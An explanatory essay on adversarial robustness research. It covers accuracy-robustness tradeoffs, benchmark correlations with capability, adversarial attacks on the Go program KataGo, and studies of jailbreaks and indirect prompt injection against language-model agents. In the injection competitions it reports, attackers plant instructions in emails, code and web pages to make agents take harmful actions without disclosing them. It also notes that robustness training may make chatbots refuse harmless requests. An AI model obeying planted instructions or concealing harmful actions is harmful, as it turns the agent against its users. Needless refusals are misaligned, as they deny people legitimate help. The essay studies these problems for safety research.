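In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task on which no training method can avoid a tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Its first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is only weakly predictive of $y$, following a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

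Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature points to the right class only about 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the right class 99.9 percent of the time. To be right more than 95 percent of the time, a classifier has to use the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to $-0.03$, so that their average indicates the wrong class 99.9 percent of the time. The same change barely affects the first feature, which is always close to 1 or $-1$. A classifier that uses only the first feature is therefore right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

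Can a classifier combine the two kinds of evidence and do well on both measures? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If its clean accuracy is at least $1 - e$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p} \, e$$

With $p = 0.95$, the first feature is misleading for 5 percent of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy errs on only 1 percent of all inputs, so it must get at least four-fifths of the misleading cases right by following the weak features. The attacker takes an input whose first feature is correct and reverses its weak features. The result looks just like a misleading case from the other class, so the classifier follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and is wrong. These inputs make up 95 percent of the total, and the classifier can be right on at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent.

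| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy ($p = 0.95$) |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More training data would not change these limits, because the conflict is in the task itself. In a photograph, the weak features might be faint patterns across thousands of pixels that people never notice but that help a model.

The proof does not show whether real photographs resemble the invented task. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on real images, the effect on clean accuracy depended on the amount of data. With few examples, the altered images served as extra training data, so adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. With the full datasets, it lowered clean accuracy. A developer with little data could improve ordinary accuracy with a method meant for defense.

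### Measured losses in image recognition

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Madry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way and got 95.2 percent clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3 percent, but the network still classified 45.8 percent of images correctly under attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to zero. On handwritten digits, an easier task, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

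*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls such losses a "robustness tax." Its example is DensePure, a leading defense in 2022 that cleans up images before classifying them. DensePure reached 84 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet, a level ordinary models had reached in 2018. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which studied ordinarily trained models, also found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to be fooled by smaller changes to an image.

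*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under a standard set of attacks, and compares nearly every one with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar design.

| Benchmark and limit on the attack | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy | Average loss, identical designs only |
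|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each pixel value by 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points, and one of the two was matched with a network of a different design. About half the matches are approximate in this way. Some of them probably understate the accuracy lost to robustness training, because Bunzel compared a popular large robust network with a much smaller ordinary one. The ImageNet comparisons may also understate the loss, because their ordinary models were trained with an older recipe when a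 better one was available.

The accuracy loss has shrunk over time. New robust models on ImageNet averaged 62.6 percent clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4 percent in 2024, while the best ordinary result rose only from 87.5 to 91.0 percent. Bunzel's newest robust models date from 2024, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the loss has kept shrinking since then.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

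Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured how far each image is from the nearest image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. The usual attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so even attacking both images could not make them identical. They found similar gaps in three other datasets after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

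They then proved that if all images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than $r$. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A cat picture changed by less than $r$ is still within $r$ of a cat picture and more than $r$ from every picture of anything else, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

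The proof assumes a set of all possible cat pictures, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but did not determine how ordinary training could produce them.

Yang and colleagues' evidence has a further problem, because a sample can pass their separation check even when no classifier for the task can be both very accurate and robust. The invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers above, is an example. If someone drew 50,000 examples from it, any two would almost certainly differ a lot in at least one of the 10,000 random features. A short calculation puts the closest pair from opposite classes about 4 apart, over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06, so the sample would easily pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full range of possible images.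 Their results show that a trade-off has not been proved for real photographs, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

Their training experiments are more persuasive. One adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8 percent of its training images but only 83.5 percent of new ones. Much of its lost accuracy therefore came from failing to generalize. The researchers added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7 percent clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust networks remained at least seven points behind.

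If poor generalization causes the accuracy loss, more data should help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra photographs and the robust model then trains on them. Yang and colleagues tested a version without the extra photographs, and most of the loss remained. Bartoldson's group used image generators to produce hundreds of millions of artificial training pictures. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 93.7 percent clean accuracy and 73.7 percent robust accuracy, both well above Madry's results. More data and computing power can therefore improve both kinds of accuracy, though ordinary models had already passed 99 percent on clean images.

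Scale alone looks unlikely to make models fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues used training runs with different model sizes, amounts of data and image quality to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

The 90 percent level is about what people achieve on the attacked images. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best model. Their average accuracy was 90.5 percent, assuming that people would also get the other 7,371 right. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look convincingly like something else. If an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog to everyone, a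 model that answers "dog" is still marked wrong. Early results suggested that attacks during training can produce invalid images too. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a model wrong answers, and some of the lost accuracy comes from a badly chosen attack limit.

### Attacks that improve image recognition

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) at Google and Johns Hopkins University used the same kind of attack to raise clean accuracy. They suspected that ordinary and attacked images interfere with each other in batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread. The two kinds of image have different averages, so a mixture gives figures that suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds but keeps separate normalization figures for each. After training, the researchers discard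 the figures for attacked images.

For ResNet-50, a common network, mixing in attacked images the usual way lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. The gains were larger for bigger networks. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image classifiers, from 84.5 to 85.2 percent. A still larger version reached 85.5 percent, a record for a model trained without extra data, and beat a model with over nine times as many parameters that had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which mainly aimed to reduce the extra computing, later re-ran AdvProp on ResNet-50 and found a gain of 0.8 points.

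Hendrycks has argued that safety researchers should stop working on adversarial robustness if it becomes the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy. In 2019, a method built on adversarial examples briefly came close to being the best way, but by 2022 a model that learned from images and captions held the record, at 91.0 percent.

Xie and colleagues also tested their models on corrupted photographs and on difficult but unaltered ones, some with fog or partly hidden objects. The results for their ordinary models give a rough estimate of $\beta$, the usual rise in a safety measure for each point of general capabilities. We can use this estimate to check whether AdvProp improved safety by more than its gain in general capabilities would by default.

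| Model | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on difficult photographs | Error score on corrupted photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, ordinary training | 81.7% | 17.9% | 62.9 |
| EfficientNet-B5, ordinary training | 83.7% | 29.4% | 62.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ordinary training | 84.5% | 37.7% | 59.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 85.2% | 44.7% | 52.9 |

Going from B5 to B7 adds 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 8.3 points on difficult photographs, a ratio of about 10. From B3 to B7, the ratio is about 7. AdvProp's gain of 0.7 points in clean accuracy would therefore normally come with 5 to 7 points on difficult photographs, and the actual gain was 7.0. On this measure, AdvProp may be safer only because it is more capable. On corrupted photographs, the expected improvement by the same comparison is 1 to 2.5 points, and the actual improvement was 6.5. AdvProp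 therefore clearly passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test on corrupted photographs but barely passes, or fails, on difficult ones.

AdvProp also has limits as a capabilities technique. It added at most 0.4 points to the smaller EfficientNets, which did best when trained with weak attacks, and each attack step requires extra computation. It also provides little evidence about defense, since Xie and colleagues were trying to improve recognition rather than stop an attacker.

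### Robust models as a starting point for new tasks

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data, which is called transfer learning. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested robust networks on 12 new image tasks. These networks mostly did as well as ordinary ones or better, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

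One network design fell from 73.7 to 56.8 percent on ImageNet when the researchers made it very robust. After they adapted it to CIFAR-10, it was right 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for the ordinary version. The differences were larger when they froze the network and trained only a simple final layer for the new task:

| New task | Ordinary network, frozen | Robust network, frozen | Ordinary network, fully retrained | Robust network, fully retrained |
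|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

Adversarially trained networks transfer better, probably because the training makes them ignore faint patterns that people also ignore and leaves them with features that are useful for more tasks. Salman and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. They found that for a given level of robustness, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Losing accuracy therefore still hurt transfer somewhat, but other benefits of robust training outweighed the harm.

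The best amount of robustness varied widely between tasks, so a developer would have to try several levels for each one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks did best after training against fairly large changes, while on most other tasks they did best with changes about a tenth as large. The biggest gains were also on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose small images had to be enlarged for the network. After full retraining, there was no clear benefit on several tasks.

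This complicates the use of clean accuracy to measure capabilities. These robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, but many are better at learning a new task, and the ability to learn many tasks is arguably closer to what people mean by general capabilities.

### Language models

Text is harder to attack in small steps than an image, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. While adapting a model to a task, it repeatedly nudges these numbers in the direction that most increases the loss. Each step also yields information about how to adjust the model's weights. FreeLB collects this information and uses it all in a single update, so the model learns from several altered versions of each sentence with about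 as much computation as one full search.

On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the method raised the average score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the average of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. Scores on some individual tasks rose more. For example, RoBERTa-large's score for judging grammar went from 67.6 to 71.1 on development data.

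Clean performance therefore improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it in image classifiers. But average scores rose by only about a point or less, and the search for perturbations still makes training take several times as much computation. The altered embeddings usually match no real word, so the gains are weak evidence that the model could withstand a person rewriting the text. Zhu and colleagues set security aside and studied the attacks as a way to improve ordinary performance, much as Xie and colleagues did with images. Judged by the researchers' aim, this is capabilities research, even though the mathematics is almost the same as in a defense.

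Both models are far smaller than the chatbots and agents of 2026, and they were trained on narrow tasks with fixed answers. Their results can't settle whether training a current agent against hostile instructions would raise or lower its ordinary performance. Robustness training may also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, a loss that a test of correct answers can miss.

A person who writes a trick question to fool a model has to use real language, and a good one often exposes something the model doesn't understand, such as a double negative. Training on such questions can teach the model the missing skill, which it may then use on ordinary questions. Redwood Research's injury classifier showed no measurable gain of this kind, but it already made very few errors on random text.

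### The 2022 analysis of capabilities externalities

In the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and a co-author assessed how much progress in various areas of safety research would add to general capabilities. They concluded that nearly all methods for adversarial robustness in vision do not improve general capabilities such as clean accuracy, and that adversarial training sharply reduces accuracy. For text, they thought that automated attacks, including attacks on embeddings, do not improve general capabilities much. They made an exception for natural examples written by people, which "seem to improve general capabilities", but gave no benchmark or effect size.

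They also judged that progress in general capabilities barely helps adversarial robustness. If both judgments are right, the two kinds of research are largely separate, and robustness needs its own effort.

The analysis of vision agrees well with Bunzel's comparison four years later, in which all but two of the matched models had lost clean accuracy. But both may miss some externalities. A leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy is unlikely to include methods like AdvProp, which use attacks to improve recognition. And a robust network that transfers better than an ordinary one will still look worse if the only measure of capabilities is clean accuracy on the original task.

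Hendrycks and his co-author listed the size of the accuracy loss among criticisms of robustness research. They noted that robustness was "anticorrelated" with general capabilities, and that improving it might still lower accuracy considerably even as researchers reduced the loss.

### What a loss of accuracy proves

A loss of clean accuracy is good evidence that a method is not ordinary capabilities research. In Madry's CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 46 points and lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. If clean accuracy is the right measure of capabilities, adversarial training passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test here for any positive value of $\beta$.

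But the loss of accuracy doesn't show that the method makes anyone safer. Mislabeling a tenth of the training images would probably lower accuracy too, and that wouldn't be safety research. The evidence for safety has to come from the attacks the model can now withstand, and adversarial training directly covers only the changes in $S$. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that shifts an image's colors while preserving its brightness, and can reduce a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 percent. Many such shifts exceed the usual cap on how much each pixel value can change.

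The loss of accuracy also gives companies a reason not to use the method. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car sees far more ordinary street signs than altered ones, so its designers may prefer the more accurate model to the more robust one. Bunzel says a company might accept a loss of 2 points as a kind of insurance premium, while a loss of 10 points could make the model unusable.

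Suppose a company can choose between an ordinary classifier, with 99.5 percent clean accuracy and no correct answers under attack, and a robust one with the 93.7 and 73.7 percent that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. If every error costs the same, the robust classifier is the better choice when

$$73.7\,q > 5.8\,(1 - q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 7 percent, or one input in 14. Few products face attacks that often. If an error under attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,270.

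A company will use the lower threshold only if it expects to pay for the damage. When the victims of an attack are strangers, such as pedestrians or people a criminal impersonates, the company may consider only its own customers' annoyance and choose the ordinary classifier. In such cases, the loss of accuracy supports the claim that industry will not provide enough robustness without outside pressure or funding.

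Research that reduces this accuracy loss is therefore hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. From 2017 to 2024, the clean accuracy of leading robust CIFAR-10 models rose by more than 6 points. This made them more capable than earlier robust models and easier to adopt, but not better than the ordinary models companies could already use. If researchers eliminate the loss, companies will have little reason besides training costs to refuse the protection, and critics will be able to argue that industry would have paid for the last part of the work itself.

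## Whether more capable models are more robust

The loss of clean accuracy shows what one training method does to a given model, but not whether models become harder to attack simply because they are more capable. If they do, robustness may not need its own researchers, because each new generation of models will be more robust than the last.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with capabilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for an answer in the test scores of existing models. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For language models, their method has four steps:

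1. Give every model the same 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Record the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Find the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model $i$ is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.
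4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, and compare the two rankings.

The comparison in step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 100 percent, and opposite rankings give −100 percent. For vision models, accuracy on ImageNet serves as the capabilities score.

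The language results come from 26 chat models with public weights, from Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Falcon with 180 billion. One component explained 70.8 percent of the variation in their capability scores. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so Ren and colleagues regard a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability as hardly distinct from a capability test. They call anything below 40 percent low. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

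| Benchmark | What the model faces | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with misleading changes to the text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people had written and shared | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
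| GCG | Jailbreaks with a computer-optimized string of text | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 97.9% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Small changes computed against each model | −41.8% |

More capable models did much better on the older language tests and on unusual photographs, but no better against jailbreaks or gradient attacks. The misleading changes in AdvGLUE barely affected how models ranked, since the unaltered tasks had a 61.7 percent correlation with capability.

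### Fixed examples and adapted attacks

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on these photographs, while performance rose steeply among more accurate networks. A fixed collection like this tests for the weak points of one old model, many of which a better model will no longer have. In a gradient attack, the attacker computes new changes to the input for each model, and so looks for that model's own weak points.

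This doesn't explain the jailbreak results, because the three jailbreak sets are transfer attacks, reused without being adapted to each model. A more likely reason is that these sets test what a model is willing to do as well as what it is able to do. A model that fails an ANLI question has misunderstood it, but one that gives in to a jailbreak may understand the request perfectly, and more knowledge only makes its answer more useful to the attacker. Some attacks only work on models with a certain level of ability. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that a few attacks at first succeeded more often as a model reasoned for longer, probably because it needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

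The two vision results also come from different networks. For ImageNet-A, Ren and colleagues used 63 standard networks. For the gradient attack, they used 63 adversarially trained networks and one standard network, and 52 of these 64 were versions of just four designs, trained against attacks of different strengths. Because clean accuracy trades off against robust accuracy, one would expect a negative correlation in such a sample. The −41.8 percent correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether ordinary improvements make a network easier or harder to attack.

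### What a correlation across models leaves out

Developers also put different amounts of effort into safety training, which can reverse the correlation between capability and robustness. Suppose a cautious developer releases three small models that resist 80, 85 and 90 percent of jailbreaks, in order of capability, and a careless one releases three larger, more capable models that resist 40, 45 and 50 percent. Each developer's more capable models are more robust, but the rank correlation across all six models is −54 percent.

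Something like this may have happened with the real models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) attacked chat models of several sizes from a single family, Qwen2.5, and the larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests. Chance may also have affected the jailbreak correlations, which come from only 26 models. A sample of that size can easily produce a correlation of up to about 39 percent in either direction when there is no real relationship, and two of the three jailbreak figures are smaller than that. The jailbreak results are good evidence that capability by itself did not bring much robustness, but weak evidence that it made models less robust.

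A high correlation across models doesn't show what a particular technique does, either. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models. But it may still show which of two methods improves calibration more when both are applied to the same model. Similarly, a method that greatly raised one model's ANLI score while leaving its other abilities unchanged would make that model more robust. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle, but they expect that once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers will raise the score in the easiest way, by using a bigger model.

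A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. The correlations are most useful for predicting which scores will rise anyway as models grow, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on those problems. By that standard, work on the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A counts as capabilities research, but work on jailbreaks doesn't.

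### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues subtract the part of a model's performance that its ordinary accuracy would predict. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on a standard test, and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy after a distribution shift. The effective robustness of the model is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\beta$ is a curve that gives the usual accuracy under the shift for ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. It does the same job as the single number $\beta$ in the standard of Hendrycks and Mazeika.

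Suppose one network scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent under the shift, and another scores 90 percent and 76 percent. If ordinary networks with 80 percent standard accuracy usually get 68 percent under the shift, and those with 90 percent usually get 80, the first network has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4. The second is still slightly more accurate under the shift, but only because it is better at recognizing images in general.

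Taori and colleagues used 78 ordinary ImageNet networks to fit a curve that predicts a network's accuracy on shifted data from its standard accuracy. They then tested 204 networks in all, including many designed or trained to be robust. On new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, standard accuracy predicted accuracy almost perfectly, and most robustness techniques did not raise accuracy above the prediction. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images. This raised the best networks only about 1 to 2 percentage points above the prediction, and one network trained on 300 million images did no better than predicted.

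This result supports the critics' view, because collecting more data is also a standard way to make models more capable. It also shows that a network's robustness to artificial changes to images, such as noise or attacks, poorly predicts how it handles natural variation.

A network can gain effective robustness just by getting worse at the standard test. On sequences of similar video frames, scored by each network's worst frame, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But those built on ResNet-50 were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore say a robustness technique should both put a model above the curve and make it more accurate under the shift than the same model without the technique. Few networks met both requirements, and none met both by a wide margin.

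### Superhuman Go programs

Models that are still worse than people at a task may fail under attack simply because they are not good enough yet. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, MIT and UC Berkeley, tested this idea by attacking a system that was far better than people. The system was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also consult that copy's neural network when planning its moves.

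The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then capturing them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

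KataGo lost less often when it examined more than the 4,096 positions per move used in the setting above. But at 10 million positions, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to the program's training. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it won 47 percent of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and the other was a new Go program with a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all of them:

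| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 81 percent of its games used less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People can hardly tell the variations apart, and they defend against all of them about equally well, but the programs had to learn to defend against each one separately. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

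These experiments are the clearest evidence that great skill at a task doesn't make a system robust. Go should have been an easy case, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the programs had trained against an opponent from the start. But that opponent was a copy of the program itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is why the weakness persisted. A program that plays only itself may never face a strategy that it wouldn't play. The result may not apply to systems that can use advice. Anyone can explain the ring trick to a beginner in a sentence, and a language model might be able to use that explanation, but a Go program can't read it.

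### Attack and defense budgets for language models

Howe and colleagues, also mostly at FAR.AI, measured how language models' robustness changes with size. Their main experiments used the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families on tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The largest Pythia model had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. The attacker could add a short string of text to the end of each input, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

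Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much better than increasing model size alone. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from over 90 percent to below 20 percent, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power. They were also better at resisting an attack placed slightly before the end of the text, a position not used in training. No model reliably resisted an attack placed at the beginning.

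To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much compute $A$ an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lay close to a straight line, so that roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

For every model size, the slope $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.8, for example, a defender who spent ten times as much would force the attacker to spend only 6.3 times as much. The attacker therefore gains when both sides increase their budgets at the same rate.

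But the lines for larger models were higher, so attackers needed more compute for a given amount of defense compute. If this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from small models on simple tasks, and it leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, Gleave (2024) argued that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance between attack and defense may not change much.

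### Giving models more time to reason

Since 2024, developers have also improved language models by letting them reason at length before answering. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra reasoning helps the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models resist attacks. They did no adversarial training for these tests and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect. On many tasks with a clear right answer, such as solving a math problem while ignoring planted instructions, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer.

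This is the best evidence so far for the critics' view of adversarial robustness. OpenAI developed long reasoning to make models better at mathematics, programming and other work, and it also made them somewhat more robust. But more reasoning often failed to stop attackers who asked for help with something harmful. They could word a request so that the model's rules did not clearly forbid it, and a model that reasons longer about an ambiguous rule may still reach the wrong answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't repair a badly written one.

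Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, got similar results from 12 smaller models with public weights. They tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, to turn it against its user's wishes. The researchers explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) increased the share of planted instructions that one model ignored from about 35 to 75 percent. It hardly changed how often models refused plainly harmful requests.

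Longer reasoning became a weakness when attackers could read it. If each token has a small chance $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for planted instructions, one model's robustness fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as its reasoning grew longer. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A password is leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, but a model does no harm if it repeats a hostile instruction while reasoning and then ignores it.

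Reasoning may also work best alongside robustness training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. It suggests that a model can apply its safety instructions to an attacked input only if the input resembles something from its training, and that adversarial training makes attacked inputs familiar. If this is right, ordinary progress on reasoning will make research on adversarial training more valuable.

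### Public competitions against recent models

Experiments with automated attacks may miss attacks that determined people can find. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran the competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports only a limited relationship between the robustness of these agents and their size, capability or reasoning time. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly in robustness. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but it made almost no difference to o3-mini.

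*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 families. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, code and web pages. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the more capable models. Across all 13 models, capability and robustness were only weakly correlated.

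The 17-fold difference between leading models shows that robustness depends heavily on the developer. But even at a 0.5 percent success rate, an attacker who keeps trying can get through, and Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated steadily throughout the competition. The competitors had advantages that real attackers often lack, such as seeing the whole conversation before planting their text. Most of the models also ran with reasoning turned off, so their scores may understate how robust they can be.

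*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, includes some newer models. On average, 19.6 percent of its attacks succeeded. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.9 percent succeeded, more than the 33.8 percent against OpenAI's much older GPT-4o-mini. Only 8.4 percent succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but under attack the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop an agent from working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 percent, because a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure is not evidence of robustness.

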